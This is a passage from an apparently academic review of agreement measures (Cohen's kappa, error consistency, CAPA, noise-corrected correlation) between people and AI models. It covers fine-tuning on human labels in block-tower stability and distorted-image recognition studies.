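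Klein and colleagues then recalculated the benchmark's results for 52 models. The main finding, that people agree with each other more than the models agree with them, held up. The ranking of the models was less certain. Every model's interval overlapped with its neighbors', so the results can distinguish models far apart in the ranking but not adjacent ones. Klein and colleagues also compared the original ranking with the rankings from 10,000 resamples using Kendall's τ, which is the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order. The average τ was 0.88, which means about 94% of pairs kept their order. Klein and colleagues give this figure as 88%, but that is τ itself.

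Klein and colleagues found the same problem in Brain-Score, a benchmark that ranks models by how closely they resemble the brain and uses the same human data for part of its score. A version of the image-and-text model CLIP stayed in first place, but any of the others in the top ten might really have been second. These intervals are less certain because Brain-Score doesn't store the models' individual answers, so they had to simulate those answers with the copying model.

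But overlapping intervals don't prove that two models are equally human-like. Athreya and Malladi point out that models that answer the same items can be compared in pairs. A researcher with one model trained on human responses and another on correct answers can resample the towers and recalculate the difference between the two κ values each time. A resample with many easy towers affects both models, so much of that noise cancels in the difference. The interval for the difference is usually narrower than the two separate intervals suggest.

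An interval around an average κ also depends on what the researcher resamples. Geirhos and colleagues based their intervals for group averages on how much κ varied from one pair of observers to another. Ten people form 45 pairs, but each person belongs to nine of them, so the 45 values of κ are not independent and the interval can be too narrow. The interval also doesn't account for how the result might have differed with other images.

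Resampling only the items accounts for variation in the choice of images but treats the people as fixed. Athreya and Malladi resample only their silhouettes. But κ ranged from 0.15 to 0.81 across their pairs of people, so another ten people might well have produced a different average. A researcher who wants to draw conclusions about new towers and new people should resample both.

*Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) uses such two-factor intervals for four image models on a two-answer task. On trials where people said they were certain, the models agreed with them between 48.0% and 52.6% of the time, and every interval included 50%. The lower estimates of how well people's answers could be predicted from other people's were all above 92%. The choice of interval hardly matters when the gap is that large, but it matters a great deal when two versions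 of one model differ by a few hundredths.

### A shared preference for one answer

Even a large, precisely measured κ may not show whether the same individual items fool people and a model. Suppose half the towers in a test are unstable, and people and the model each say "falls" for 83% of the unstable towers and 57% of the stable ones. If their answers are otherwise independent, the stable towers that fool a person are no more likely than other stable towers to fool the model.

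Both are right about 83% of the unstable towers and 43% of the stable ones, or 63% overall. They agree on 61.4% of the towers, but the agreement beyond chance depends on how the researcher calculates it:

| What the researcher compares | Observed agreement | Expected agreement | κ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right or wrong, all towers (error consistency) | 0.614 | 0.534 | 0.17 |
| "Falls" or "stands", all towers | 0.614 | 0.580 | 0.08 |
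| Unstable towers only | 0.718 | 0.718 | 0 |
| Stable towers only | 0.510 | 0.510 | 0 |

Error consistency is 0.17 because both observers say "falls" too often and so make most of their errors on stable towers. Calculating κ from the answers themselves removes the agreement that comes from saying "falls" 70% of the time, which leaves 0.08. This remainder arises because both observers can tell unstable towers from stable ones to some extent, and it disappears when κ is calculated separately for each class.

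Two people in this test would also have a κ of 0.17 with each other, so a study could truthfully report that the model agrees with people as well as they agree with one another. Yet the model has learned nothing about which stable towers look unstable.

A second model could also be right 63% of the time but have no bias, so that it is right on 63% of each class. Its κ with the same people would be exactly 0. Training that only made this model predict "falls" more often would raise κ to 0.17 without changing its accuracy. A developer could get the same increase by lowering the model's threshold for predicting "falls", without using people's answers about any particular tower.

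The shared bias is still a real resemblance, and it would help predict how many people will call a tower unstable. But the accuracy pattern shows it more clearly than κ does. Calculating κ separately for stable and unstable towers would show whether the model also shares people's errors on particular towers. Within one class, κ is the same whether it is calculated from the answers or from their correctness.

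Athreya and Malladi rewrite κ in a form that explains the example:

κ = 2·Cov(m, p) / (1 − expected)

Here m is 1 if the model gets an item right and 0 if it doesn't, p is the share of people who get it right, and Cov is their covariance, which is positive when the two tend to be high on the same items. In the tower test, the model's and people's accuracies are both 0.20 above average on unstable towers and 0.20 below on stable ones. The covariance is therefore 0.04, and κ is again 0.08 / 0.466 = 0.17. Anything that makes some items harder for both observers raises κ in this way, even something as obvious as heavy blur.

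Researchers can avoid that by scoring each level of difficulty separately. Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, calculated scores for each type and strength of image distortion and grouped the conditions by how far people's accuracy had fallen. The models' ranking depended on the group, which one average over all the images would have hidden. Convolutional networks, an older design that builds up an image from small patches, resembled people more than vision transformers did when the distortion was moderate, and less when it was severe. In the most distorted group, people were no better than chance and hardly agreed with each other, so researchers can infer little about a model from a low κ there.

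### Human–human agreement is not a ceiling

A model can agree with people more often than they agree with each other, although Xu and colleagues, like many researchers, describe the agreement between people as an upper bound for models. Suppose that on each item of a test with two possible answers, 70% of people give one answer and 30% give the other. Two people chosen at random both give the common answer 49% of the time and both give the rare one 9% of the time, so they agree on 58% of the items. A model that always gives the common answer agrees with a random person on 70% of them.

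Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022) reached the same conclusion from simulations in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*. A model could agree with the people who labelled its data more than they agreed with each other, especially when their labels were noisy or they applied different rules.

The same is true of κ. On the 100 towers of the previous section, the model that gave the most popular answer had a κ of 0.40 with a random person, compared with 0.26 between two people. Wolff and colleagues calculated that the highest average κ any set of answers could have reached on the 2021 benchmark was 0.674, with an accuracy of 67%, while the average between people was 0.43. For a fixed number of correct answers, average κ is highest when the answers are right on the images most people got right and wrong on those most people got wrong, with small adjustments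 for each person's accuracy. The researchers tried every possible number of correct answers in each condition and kept the best.

No real model is likely to reach 0.674. Wolff and colleagues' strategy uses the recorded answers of the same people it is meant to match, so it also reproduces their accidental slips. With only a few people per condition, those slips strongly affect the score. A model based only on how people tend to answer would score lower, though it could still exceed 0.43.

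In Athreya and Malladi's silhouette test, four commercial models scored above 0.489, the average agreement between people. The highest, Claude Opus 4.6, reached 0.59, but the interval around its score included the human average, and one of the ten people scored 0.616 against the other nine. They sensibly conclude that the best models agree with the group about as well as its most typical members do.

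An agreement score above the human average isn't always good, as the simulated students in the previous section showed. On items where people split 70–30, a model that agrees with them 70% of the time is too predictable to resemble a person.

The human figure also has to be calculated in the same way as the model's. A majority vote is less noisy than any single person's answer, so agreement with it is higher. On the 100 towers, an ordinary person has a κ of 0.26 with another person but 0.40 with the majority. If a study scored a model against the majority but used agreement between pairs of people as the ceiling, an ordinary simulated person would score far above that ceiling.

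*HumanVQA* (2026), which compares people and models on questions about images, avoids this by scoring each participant against the consensus of the others. People scored 0.63 and 0.51 in two of the viewing conditions, but only 0.37 and 0.39 when they saw the image briefly. The best models reached about 0.4, well below people in the first two conditions and about equal to them in the others.

Using the share of people who were right, instead of a majority vote, largely avoids the problem. When Athreya and Malladi scored each person against the other nine this way, the average was 0.487, almost the same as the 0.489 for pairs.

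Resnick, Kong and colleagues (2021), in *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels*, recommend scoring a model against one person at a time and averaging the results. They also suggest a more informative comparison than a ceiling, called rater equivalence, which is the smallest number of people whose combined judgment does as well as the model. It doesn't require anyone to decide the highest possible score. With the 70–30 split, one person agrees with a new person on 58% of the items, the majority of three people on 61%, and the majority of five on 63%. A model that agrees with people 61% of the time therefore has a rater equivalence of three.

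### Which wrong answer

On tasks with more than two answers, κ counts two different wrong answers to an item as agreement. To avoid this, Xu, Bikakis and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Error Alignment for Decision-Making Systems*, propose misclassification agreement, which calculates κ from the answers to only the items that both observers got wrong. This is wrong-choice agreement corrected for chance. In the earlier example, a person and a model were both wrong about 12 photographs and gave the same wrong answer to 6 of them. If each spreads its wrong answers evenly over fifteen categories, they would agree by chance about 7% of the time, and the score is (0.50 − 0.07) / (1 − 0.07), or about 0.46. If both say "dog" for half of their errors and their other wrong answers rarely match, chance agreement is about 25% and the score falls to 0.33, because the correction removes some of the agreement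 that comes from both often saying "dog".

The set of photographs used to calculate misclassification agreement depends on the model's errors. If further training corrects some of those errors, the next score covers fewer photographs, probably the harder ones. The score can therefore change even if the model gives the same wrong answer as before on each remaining photograph. The measure is also useless for block towers, where two observers who are both wrong must have given the same answer.

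Xu and colleagues propose a second measure, class-level error similarity, for cases in which the observers didn't see the same items. For each true category, it compares how often the two observers give each wrong answer, such as how often they call a bear a dog or a cat. It needs only a table of these counts, so a researcher can apply it to old studies whose individual answers are lost. But it can't distinguish two observers who mistake the same bears for dogs from two who mistake different bears for dogs.

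### Agreement between probabilities

In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) measured how much language models' mistakes overlap, because a model is a poor check on another that tends to make the same mistakes. Their measure, Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement (CAPA), distinguishes between different wrong answers and uses the probabilities the models assign to each answer.

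For each item, CAPA multiplies the probabilities that the two models give to the same answer and adds up the products over all the answers. The average over items is the observed agreement. It is how often the models would agree if each drew its answers at random according to its probabilities. The expected agreement is

expected = a1·a2 + (1 − a1)(1 − a2) / (K − 1)

where a1 and a2 are the average probabilities the models give to the correct answer and K is the number of possible answers. (If K varies between items, the formula uses the average of 1/(K − 1).) The rest of the calculation is the same as for κ.

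Goel and colleagues give an example with two items and two possible answers. The first model gives the first answer probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8 on the two items, and the second model gives it 0.7 and 0.6. The first answer is correct for the first item but wrong for the second. Both models choose the first answer each time, so they are right and wrong on the same items, and error consistency is a perfect 1. The observed agreement for CAPA is the average of 0.66 and 0.56, which is 0.61. Both models give the correct answer an average probability of 0.55, so the expected agreement is 0.505, and CAPA is 0.105 / 0.495, or about 0.21.

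CAPA can also compare a model with a person, if the researcher gives the person's answer a probability of 1. But it then rewards a model for overstating how much people agree, whereas NLL penalizes this. On the 100 towers, a model that gives each answer a probability equal to the share of people who chose it gets a CAPA of 0.26 with a random person. The score rises to 0.40 if the model puts all its probability on the most popular answer.

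The expected agreement also assumes that unrelated models would spread their wrong answers evenly. But any two competent observers will mistake a blurred bear for a dog more often than for a truck, and CAPA counts the resulting matches as agreement beyond chance. With only two possible answers, CAPA has the same weakness as error consistency when observers share a bias. Goel and colleagues prove that the two measures are identical for two-answer tasks if each observer puts all its probability on one answer, so the biased tower test would again produce 0.17.

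Researchers with many answers per item can instead correlate the model's outputs with people's average answers. *Pixels over Symbols* (2026) does this with a correction for noise. It splits the human responses into two halves and correlates the averages of each half across items, which shows how reliable they are. It does the same for the model and then calculates

corrected correlation = r(model, people) / √(r(model, model) × r(people, people))

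If the model correlates with people at 0.40, the two halves of the human data correlate at 0.64, and the model gives the same outputs on every run, the corrected value is 0.40 / √0.64 = 0.50. The correction avoids lowering a model's score just because the researcher collected few human answers.

In *Pixels over Symbols*, the correlation between models and people ranked the models in almost the same order as κ did. The two measures correlated at 0.94 across models, so they probably share some weaknesses. In the biased tower test, if all the towers within each class were equally likely to get the answer "falls", the corrected correlation would be 1. The model would have captured everything systematic in people's answers, but that would be only the rate of "falls" answers for each class, 83% and 57%. As with κ, researchers have to look within each class to discover this.

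### What a report of agreement should state

- How accurate the people and the model are in each class or condition, and how often each of them gives each answer.
- κ overall and within each class, with the highest value that the two accuracies allow.
- The numbers of items, people and answers per item, and whether the intervals come from resampling items, people or both. A comparison of two models needs an interval for the difference between them.
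- The agreement between people, from the same calculation and the same conditions as the model's.
- The read-out, and what happened to outputs that contained no usable answer. Athreya and Malladi leave these out and don't count them as errors.
- For tasks with more than two answers, how often the model gave the person's wrong answer, with the number of items in each denominator.
- NLL, if the model's probabilities are available.

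## Block towers: one human answer per picture

Schulze Buschoff and colleagues fine-tuned copies of one model on the same 10,000 pictures of block towers. Some copies learned from the correct answers and others from people's answers, one per picture. On new towers, the copies that learned from people agreed with people about twice as well. They also became much better at predicting which towers would fall, even though more than a third of the answers they learned from were wrong.

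### The towers and the participants

The towers come from a simulated world called Cubeworld. Each tower is a stack of two to seven colored blocks in a bare gray room, and the blocks' size, rotation and sideways offset vary at random. A taller tower has more places to fail, so the researchers gave taller towers smaller offsets, which kept about half the towers stable at every height. A model therefore can't predict stability well from height alone.

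The models used to compare the two kinds of label were trained only on towers of two to four blocks. About 100 paid participants judged about 100 pictures each, spending roughly six seconds per picture, and no two participants judged the same picture. Their answers matched the simulation on 63.5% of the pictures, so about 3,650 labels were wrong. The data didn't show which labels were wrong or how many other people would have given the same answer.

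The researchers don't report how often people said "falls", but the other figures give a rough idea. The correlation between people's answers and the correct ones was 0.27. If half the towers fall and people say "falls" for a share r of all the towers, then

correlation = (2 × overlap − 1) / (2·√(r(1 − r)))

With an overlap of 63.5%, the correlation is 0.27 only if people said "falls" for about half of the training towers, or between 40% and 60% allowing for rounding. At the 77% implied by Zhang, Wu and colleagues' experiment, the correlation would have been 0.32. A general habit of saying "falls" therefore can't explain most of the wrong labels.

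### The model and the three tests

The researchers used the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2-VL, an open model that takes images and text as input. The 2-billion-parameter version gave less consistent results across training runs. They kept the original weights fixed and trained small additions called low-rank adapters. An adapter adds the product of two thin matrices to a large weight matrix. If the large matrix is 1,000 by 1,000, it has a million weights, while an adapter of rank 16, the size used here, has only 32,000. Training therefore takes less computation, and the model is less likely to lose abilities it already has. The researchers trained the model on the 10,000 pictures ten times over and averaged the results of three runs with different random seeds.

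They then compared the models with people on three sets of pictures.

| Test | Pictures | Participants | People's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated towers of 2–7 blocks | 120 | 100 | 63% |
| Photographs of real towers of 2–4 blocks | 100 | 107 | 66% |
| Simulated pyramids of 3–15 blocks | 80 | 100 | 72% |

The photographs of wooden blocks come from a 2016 study by Lerer, Gross and Fergus. People's answers come from *Visual cognition in multimodal large language models* (2023), which tested several models without fine-tuning them. Only GPT-4V's answers were related to people's, and only weakly (R² = 0.066).

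The pyramids test causal reasoning. One block in each pyramid is red, and the question is whether any other block would fall if the red one were not there. A person or model has to imagine the pyramid without that block and judge whether the rest would stand, so one that can do this should also be able to judge an ordinary tower.

### Twice the agreement

These are the average values of κ between the models and people:

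| Training | Simulated towers | Photographs | Pyramids |
|---|---|---|---|
| Towers, correct answers | 0.17 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Towers, human answers | 0.35 | 0.31 | −0.01 |
| Pyramids, correct answers | 0.01 | −0.03 | 0.42 |

Training on people's answers raised the model's agreement with people (κ) from 0.17 to 0.35 on simulated towers and from 0.10 to 0.31 on photographs. Neither people's answers nor correct answers helped the model agree with people about pyramids.

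Before training, the model's accuracy was close to chance at every height. Training on human answers raised it considerably, including on towers taller than any in the training set, though training on correct answers raised it slightly more. On photographs, however, the human-trained model was more accurate. Pooling answers across similar towers can explain how a model learns from answers that are often wrong, but not why the human-trained model did better on photographs, since an ideal model trained on correct answers would make no mistakes.

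The model with the highest κ in the table, 0.42, was trained on correct answers for pyramids of three and six blocks. It agreed with people about pyramids more than the human-trained tower model agreed with them about towers. Training on correct answers can therefore produce considerable agreement with people on some tasks. The researchers didn't collect human answers for the training pyramids, so nobody knows whether training on those would have raised κ further.

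The preprint plots the agreement between people next to these results but doesn't print the values, so readers can compare the bars by eye but can't calculate how far each model is from the human level.

### Agreement that comes from being right

Some of this agreement may come only from accuracy, depending on how the researchers calculated κ. Their formula measures error consistency, which is always 0 when one observer is perfect, as the correct answers are. But they report a high κ between the truth-trained model and the correct answers, so they must have calculated that κ from the "yes" and "no" answers themselves. They probably did the same for the comparisons with people.

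This matters because κ calculated from answers also rewards two observers for being right about the same towers. Suppose half the towers fall, people and the model each say "falls" about half the time, and their errors are independent. If their accuracies are h and a, then

κ = (2a − 1)(2h − 1)

People judged 63% of the simulated towers correctly, so the second factor is 0.26. A model that judged 70% of them correctly would get a κ of 0.10 even if it shared no more errors with people than expected by chance, and a perfect model would get 0.26. The next table shows the same calculation for all three tests, assuming that about half the photographed towers fall. Its last column shows the highest κ from the experiment for each kind of picture.

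| Test | Model right 70% | Model right 90% | Model always right | Highest κ in the experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated towers | 0.10 | 0.21 | 0.26 | 0.35 (human answers) |
| Photographs | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.31 | 0.31 (human answers) |
| Pyramids | 0.18 | 0.35 | 0.44 | 0.42 (correct answers) |

A perfect model would reach a κ of only 0.26, so accuracy alone can't explain the human-trained model's 0.35. On photographs, the human-trained model's κ of 0.31 equals a perfect model's, even though it certainly misjudged some towers. So on both sets of towers, its judgments must have had something in common with people's besides correct answers.

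By contrast, most of the pyramid model's 0.42 could come from the model and people both being right about the easier pyramids. None of the fine-tuned models was right more than 91% of the time on the sizes it had trained on, and at that accuracy independent errors would give about 0.36. Shared correct answers could also account for most of the truth-trained tower model's 0.17. Its accuracy was between 68% and 83% on towers of the heights it had trained on, and independent errors would give 0.09 at 68% and 0.17 at 83%. The model may have learned few or none of people's errors from the correct answers.

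If the researchers used error consistency to compare the models with people, independent errors would give a κ of 0 under the same assumptions. All three models would then share errors with people, and the human-trained tower model would still share more than the truth-trained one.

### The limit that accuracy sets

With error consistency, unequal accuracies also limit κ. The highest accuracy of the truth-trained model at any height it trained on was 0.83. With people at 0.63, the maximum κ is then

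2 × 0.63 × 0.17 / (0.63 + 0.83 − 2 × 0.63 × 0.83) ≈ 0.52

The researchers don't give an average accuracy for the human-trained model. If it was 0.70, the model's maximum κ would be about 0.84, and its actual κ of 0.35 would be 41% of that. The truth-trained model's κ of 0.17 is 33% of its own maximum, so the two models would be much closer on this measure than on κ itself.

But this comparison probably makes the two models look more alike than they are. The test included towers of five to seven blocks, on which the truth-trained model did worse, so its overall accuracy was probably well below 0.83. The human-trained model was also only slightly less accurate than the truth-trained one. If the truth-trained model's accuracy were actually 0.74 and the human-trained model's 0.70, their limits would be 0.75 and 0.84, and they would reach 23% and 41% of those limits.

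Even the limit of 0.52 leaves plenty of room for a κ of 0.35. The truth-trained model could have agreed with people as well as the human-trained model did, without losing any accuracy, if it had made its errors on the right towers. (If κ comes from the answers themselves, the limits are about 0.60 and 0.86, and the same is true.)

### How certain is the difference?

The researchers computed confidence intervals by resampling the κ values of the 300 model–person pairs (three training runs times 100 people). All the pairs depend on the same 120 pictures and three runs, so the intervals don't measure how much the result might change with other towers or more training runs.

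A rough calculation suggests that the choice of towers is not a serious problem. If κ is computed from answers and people say "falls" about half the time, a κ of 0.17 means agreement on 58.5% of the towers and 0.35 means agreement on 67.5%. The difference is about 11 towers out of 120. Suppose the two models give different answers on 40 towers, and people split 80–20 on each. To produce that difference, the human-trained model would have to side with the majority on 29 of them and the truth-trained model on the other 11. Allowing for the choice of towers, the 95% interval for the difference in κ would then be about 0.06 to 0.30.

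Three training runs are too few to show how much κ varies between runs, and the 2-billion-parameter model's uneven results are a reason for some caution. Repeating the experiment with ten runs per label could settle the question and would take few resources.

### Habits or particular towers

Agreement beyond what accuracy explains doesn't prove that the model learned which towers fool people, because a shared tendency to answer "falls" for tall towers would also raise κ. In the training set, people answered "falls" about half the time overall, but they may have done so less often for towers of two blocks and more often for towers of four. A model could extend that pattern to the test towers, which had up to seven blocks.

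Suppose people say "falls" for 40% of the towers with two to four blocks and 60% of the taller ones, while the model does so for 20% and 80%. People are right 63% of the time and the model 70%, and their errors are otherwise independent. Calculated from answers, κ is then 0.22, compared with 0.10 without the shared habit of saying "falls" more often for taller towers. The model's answers would still carry no information about how people see a particular tower beyond its height and whether it falls. Training on correct answers would not encourage this habit, because half the towers at each height stand.

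The researchers could test this by reporting how often people and each model said "falls" for stable and unstable towers at each height, and by calculating κ within each of those groups. They already have the data. Each group has only ten pictures, which is too few for a reliable κ, but the average κ over all twelve groups would be informative.

### The missing control

Human answers contain many errors, and those errors follow people's perception. To separate the effects of these two properties, the researchers would need a third set of labels, made by changing a randomly chosen 36.5% of the correct answers. These labels would be wrong as often as people's answers, but their errors would be unrelated to how people see towers. The study doesn't include this control.

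On simulated towers, random errors probably wouldn't have doubled κ. An ideal model would average them out and give the correct answers. A real model would become less accurate and might make its extra errors on towers that people also find hard, but in the earlier example of 100 towers, such errors raised raw agreement by only about one percentage point. In the experiment, the human-trained model's raw agreement was about nine points higher, if κ was calculated from answers. So the pattern of people's errors, or at least their habits, must have made some difference.

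The control matters more for photographs. The truth-trained model had learned to judge simulated towers, but on photographs it did better than chance only for towers of four blocks, and some of the study's models did worse than chance at other heights. The researchers suspect that their models relied on details that predict stability only in the simulated pictures. Wrong labels make such details less useful during training, so random errors might also have improved the model's performance on photographs.

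Another of their results fits this suspicion. The truth-trained models that did well on simulated towers of two to four blocks tended to do badly on photographs of towers of two or three blocks. The human-trained model did slightly worse on simulated towers and better on photographs, as we would expect from this trade-off for any model that fits the simulation less closely. It may have done better on photographs because people judge towers by features that look the same in both kinds of picture, such as a large overhang. Or the human labels may only have kept it from learning the quirks of the simulation.

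A second control would show whether the model had learned more than people's habits. The researchers could shuffle people's answers among towers with the same height and correct answer. People's accuracy and how often they say "falls" would stay the same for each kind of tower, but each answer would be paired with a different picture. If a model trained on these shuffled answers still reached a κ of 0.35, the individual answers would have added nothing. Neither control requires new participants.

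The model's pretraining complicates all these comparisons. In *From Diagnosis to Improvement*, Han, Gao and colleagues (2025) attribute much of vision language models' poor spatial and physical reasoning to human-like biases and a lack of deep reasoning. If Qwen2-VL already had some of people's biases about towers, training on human answers might bring them out, while training on correct answers might suppress them. The model could then resemble people in ways it didn't learn from the 10,000 answers.

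### Transfer to real towers and other tasks

The improvement on photographs is the most surprising result, because the model was fine-tuned only on simulated towers and none of its labels came from the people who judged the photographs. The effect of human answers therefore transferred to new images and new observers. It didn't transfer to the pyramids, which look much like the training towers but came with a different question. For this model, at least, changing the question mattered more than changing how the blocks looked.

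Training on more varied tasks can also improve transfer. Schulze Buschoff and colleagues trained models on correct answers to 5,000 towers and 5,000 pyramids together. These models did well on both tasks, handled photographs somewhat better, and agreed with people more than the tower-only model did on both simulated and real towers. No model was trained on human answers to both tasks, so the results don't show how much human answers would add to more varied training. The abstract of the published version, *Testing the Limits of Fine-Tuning for Improving Visual Cognition*, limits the negative conclusion about transfer to "task-specific fine-tuning", which fits these results better than the preprint's broader wording.

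Another approach is to teach a model to describe the scene. In *Physics Context Builders*, Balazadeh (2025) fine-tuned small models to write detailed physical descriptions that a larger model then used in its reasoning. This worked on both real and simulated scenes, and one test was to judge whether a tower was stable.

Transfer might also fail because the model only looks at towers and never builds any. Schulze Buschoff, Voudouris and colleagues (2026) tested this idea in *Can Vision Language Models Learn Intuitive Physics from Interaction?* with a newer model, Qwen3-VL, which has 8 billion parameters. In some tasks, the model said how far to move a misplaced block to make a tower more stable or taller. In another, it judged whether a tower would stand. One version of the model learned by trial and error, proposing 16 answers for each picture and receiving a reward for each one. In the building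 tasks, the reward depended on where the block ended up. The other version learned from examples of the correct answer.

Both versions became very good at the tasks they had practiced. On new simulated towers, the trial-and-error version judged stability correctly 94% of the time and the other version 97%. On the 100 photographs used in the 2025 study, they were right 60% and 59% of the time, compared with 66% for people. With so few photographs, the margin of error is about ten percentage points either way, so the versions' scores are hard to tell apart from people's or from guessing. Still, both versions' accuracy fell by more than 30 points from simulated to real towers, and learning by trial and error did not prevent the drop.

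Transfer between the building tasks was also poor. A model that had learned to center a block on top of a tower earned almost the maximum reward of 20, but its average reward fell to slightly below zero when the block started on the floor beside the tower and had further to go. Transfer was better when the tasks used the same pictures. After practicing centering the top block, the trial-and-error model judged stability correctly 79% of the time, and the version that learned from examples did so 62% of the time. Both tasks depend on how far the top block is off center.

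The researchers also tested whether the model contained the information needed to judge a tower, by training simple classifiers on its internal activity. The classifiers identified stable towers almost perfectly, even before the model was fine-tuned. But this doesn't show that the model understood stability, because a few pixels along the central horizontal line of these pictures were enough to give the answer. A model that learns from correct answers can use those pixels to get nearly every simulated tower right, but they won't help it with a photograph.

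Training on human answers might discourage that kind of shortcut, since people presumably don't judge towers by a few pixels. Schulze Buschoff and colleagues didn't test this in the 2026 experiments, which used only correct answers and simulated rewards. A test could train one version of Qwen3-VL on human answers for the same towers and another on randomly corrupted correct answers, then compare both on the photographs with the version trained on correct answers.

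## Object recognition: many human answers per picture

In the tower experiment, each training picture came with one person's answer. When several people label each picture, a researcher can instead train the model on the proportion who gave each answer, such as 60% "bear", 30% "dog" and 10% "cat" for the blurred photograph described earlier. Machine-learning researchers call this soft-label training, as opposed to training on hard labels, which each name a single category.

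### Training on the spread of answers

Peterson, Battleday and colleagues (2019), in *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust*, collected about 51 human answers for each of 10,000 tiny photographs (511,400 in total) from CIFAR-10, a standard set of pictures in ten categories. They reasoned that mistakes are informative, since a network that mistakes a dog for a cat has probably learned more than one that mistakes a dog for a truck.

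They started with eight image networks that had already learned from 50,000 other CIFAR-10 pictures. They fine-tuned copies on nine-tenths of the 10,000 photographs and tested them on the rest. These are the results for one network, VGG, where a lower cross-entropy means a better prediction of people's answers:

| Target in fine-tuning | Cross-entropy with people's answers |
|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 0.71 |
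| Correct category | 0.54 |
| People's average answers for that category | 0.42 |
| People's answers to that photograph | 0.34 |

In the third row, every photograph of a cat has the same target, the average of people's answers to all the cat photographs. Training on these averages accounts for 0.12 of the 0.20 difference between training on correct labels and training on human answers, so more than half of the benefit required no information about individual photographs.

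Some of the benefit may also come from lower confidence, since any softer target makes a network less sure of its answers. Averaging the predictions of all eight networks before fine-tuning used no human answers, yet it gave a cross-entropy of 0.41, about as good as VGG with category averages.

In *Distributions In, Distributions Out*, Singh, Tiwari and colleagues (2025) compared training on the spread of answers with training on the majority answer, using 1,103 of the same photographs, chosen to include more contested ones. Training on the spread reduced the divergence from people's answers from 0.596 to 0.406, while accuracy stayed at about 78%. This suggests that a model can learn the right answer from the majority label alone, but not how much people disagree.

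Collecting fifty answers per picture is expensive, and a few may be enough. In *Same Target, Different Basins*, Gheibi and Ghazizadeh (2026) trained networks from scratch on these photographs and measured the NLL of people's answers (lower is better). The NLL was 0.51 when they trained on the proportions of all the answers, 0.59 with the proportions of only five simulated answers per photograph, and 0.73 with the majority vote of all the answers. Training on five answers therefore predicted people's answers better than training on the majority vote of fifty, though the majority-trained network probably scored poorly partly because it was overconfident.

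All these studies measured agreement with people on photographs from the same collection as the training photographs, using answers from the same experiment. Peterson and colleagues also tested their networks on less similar photographs, but measured only how often the networks chose the correct label. Training on human answers raised this accuracy from 49.4% to 51.4%.

### Four models and two experiments

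Hou tested whether the benefit extends to new kinds of image and to a separate experiment. The training data are 18,080 images with 84,523 human responses, fewer than five per image on average, from model-vs-human, the 2021 benchmark of distorted photographs. People saw each image for 200 milliseconds and then a noise pattern, which limits further visual processing, as Wolff and colleagues explain.

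Some of these responses are close to guesses. Xu and colleagues found that in 11 of the benchmark's 65 distorted conditions, people's accuracy was not clearly above chance. The training target is also imprecise when each image has few responses. If 10% of people would call the bear in one image a cat, a set of four responses will include no "cat" about two-thirds of the time.

The benchmark has seventeen sets of images. Hou held out one set at a time (blurred images, images with random noise, or sketches) and used the other sixteen for training and validation, leaving out any other versions of the held-out photographs.

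The four models have three or four billion parameters. Qwen3.5-4B and LFM2.5-VL-3B are general-purpose models that accept images and text. Intern-Decision-4B and d1-3B are versions of them trained further to choose from a fixed list of options. Each model received the image and the benchmark's sixteen categories, and the probabilities it assigned to the categories were its prediction. Hou averaged these probabilities over two orders of the list to reduce the effect of any bias toward early or late options.

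As in the tower study, fine-tuning changed only small adapters. Four models, three held-out sets and three random seeds gave 36 matched comparisons between human and correct labels. For each comparison, Hou resampled both images and people 2,000 times to get a 95% interval for the difference in NLL. The comparisons share many images and people, so they are not independent.

Before testing, Hou also corrected the temperature of the models trained on correct labels. Otherwise, models trained on human labels could have scored better just because they were less confident. In a later experiment, the Qwen models trained on correct labels needed temperatures of 1.7 to 2.0, which soften their probabilities considerably, while those trained on human responses needed about 1.

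Hou mainly asked whether the two specialized models are better starting points for predicting people. Before fine-tuning, these models had a lower NLL than their general-purpose counterparts in all six comparisons on the separate experiment. Fine-tuning on human responses reduced or reversed this advantage in 16 of 18 comparisons. A model that predicts people well before fine-tuning may therefore not do so afterwards.

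### New distortions: human labels win

On the held-out distortions, fine-tuning on human responses gave a lower NLL than fine-tuning on ground-truth labels in all 36 comparisons. The interval for the difference excluded zero in 32 of them.

The difference was less clear in the models' most probable answers. Error consistency was clearly higher with human labels in 19 of the 36 comparisons, and the difference was uncertain in the rest. Accuracy was clearly higher with correct labels in 22 comparisons and with human labels in two. Human labels mainly improved the models' probabilities, and they often lowered accuracy somewhat.

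Hou's split of the cross-entropy, mentioned earlier, shows what the models had learned about people's mistakes. Let a be the share of people who identify an image correctly and b the model's probability for the correct category. Then

cross-entropy = [−a log b − (1 − a) log(1 − b)] + (1 − a) × CE(wrong answers)

The part in brackets measures how well the model predicts whether people will be right, and the other part measures how well it predicts which mistake they will make. CE(wrong answers) is the cross-entropy over only the wrong categories, after rescaling the shares of people's answers and the model's probabilities so that each set adds up to 1.

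Suppose one model matches people's answers to the bear example, giving 0.6 to "bear", 0.3 to "dog" and 0.1 to "cat". A second model gives 0.8 to "bear" and 0.1 to each of the others. The table shows each model's penalty for this image and for a clearer one, which 80% of people call a bear, 15% a dog and 5% a cat. Each model gives both images the same probabilities.

| Image and model | Whether people err | Which error | Total |
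|---|---|---|---|
| Blurred image, first model | 0.673 | 0.225 | 0.898 |
| Blurred image, second model | 0.778 | 0.277 | 1.055 |
| Clearer image, first model | 0.592 | 0.112 | 0.704 |
| Clearer image, second model | 0.500 | 0.139 | 0.639 |

The first model predicts the type of error better for both images because it has learned that people mistake this bear for a dog three times as often as for a cat. But it predicts too many errors on the clearer image, so its total for that image is worse.

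On the held-out distortions, human labels reduced the second part of the cross-entropy in all 36 comparisons, including the four in which the total NLL was uncertain. The reductions ranged from 0.03 to 0.13, and every interval excluded zero. The models had therefore learned something about which mistakes people make that also applied to a kind of distortion they had not trained on.

Hou also tried to predict individual people's answers. Adding a person's four previous images and answers to the input lowered the NLL from 1.477 to 1.467, while using another person's answers to the same four images gave 1.482. The effect is small, and each figure comes from a single training run.

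### Three substitutes for human answers

Human responses differ from correct labels in several ways. They are softer, they show which categories people tend to confuse, and they show how people responded to each image. Hou trained Qwen and Intern-Decision on three other targets to separate these effects:

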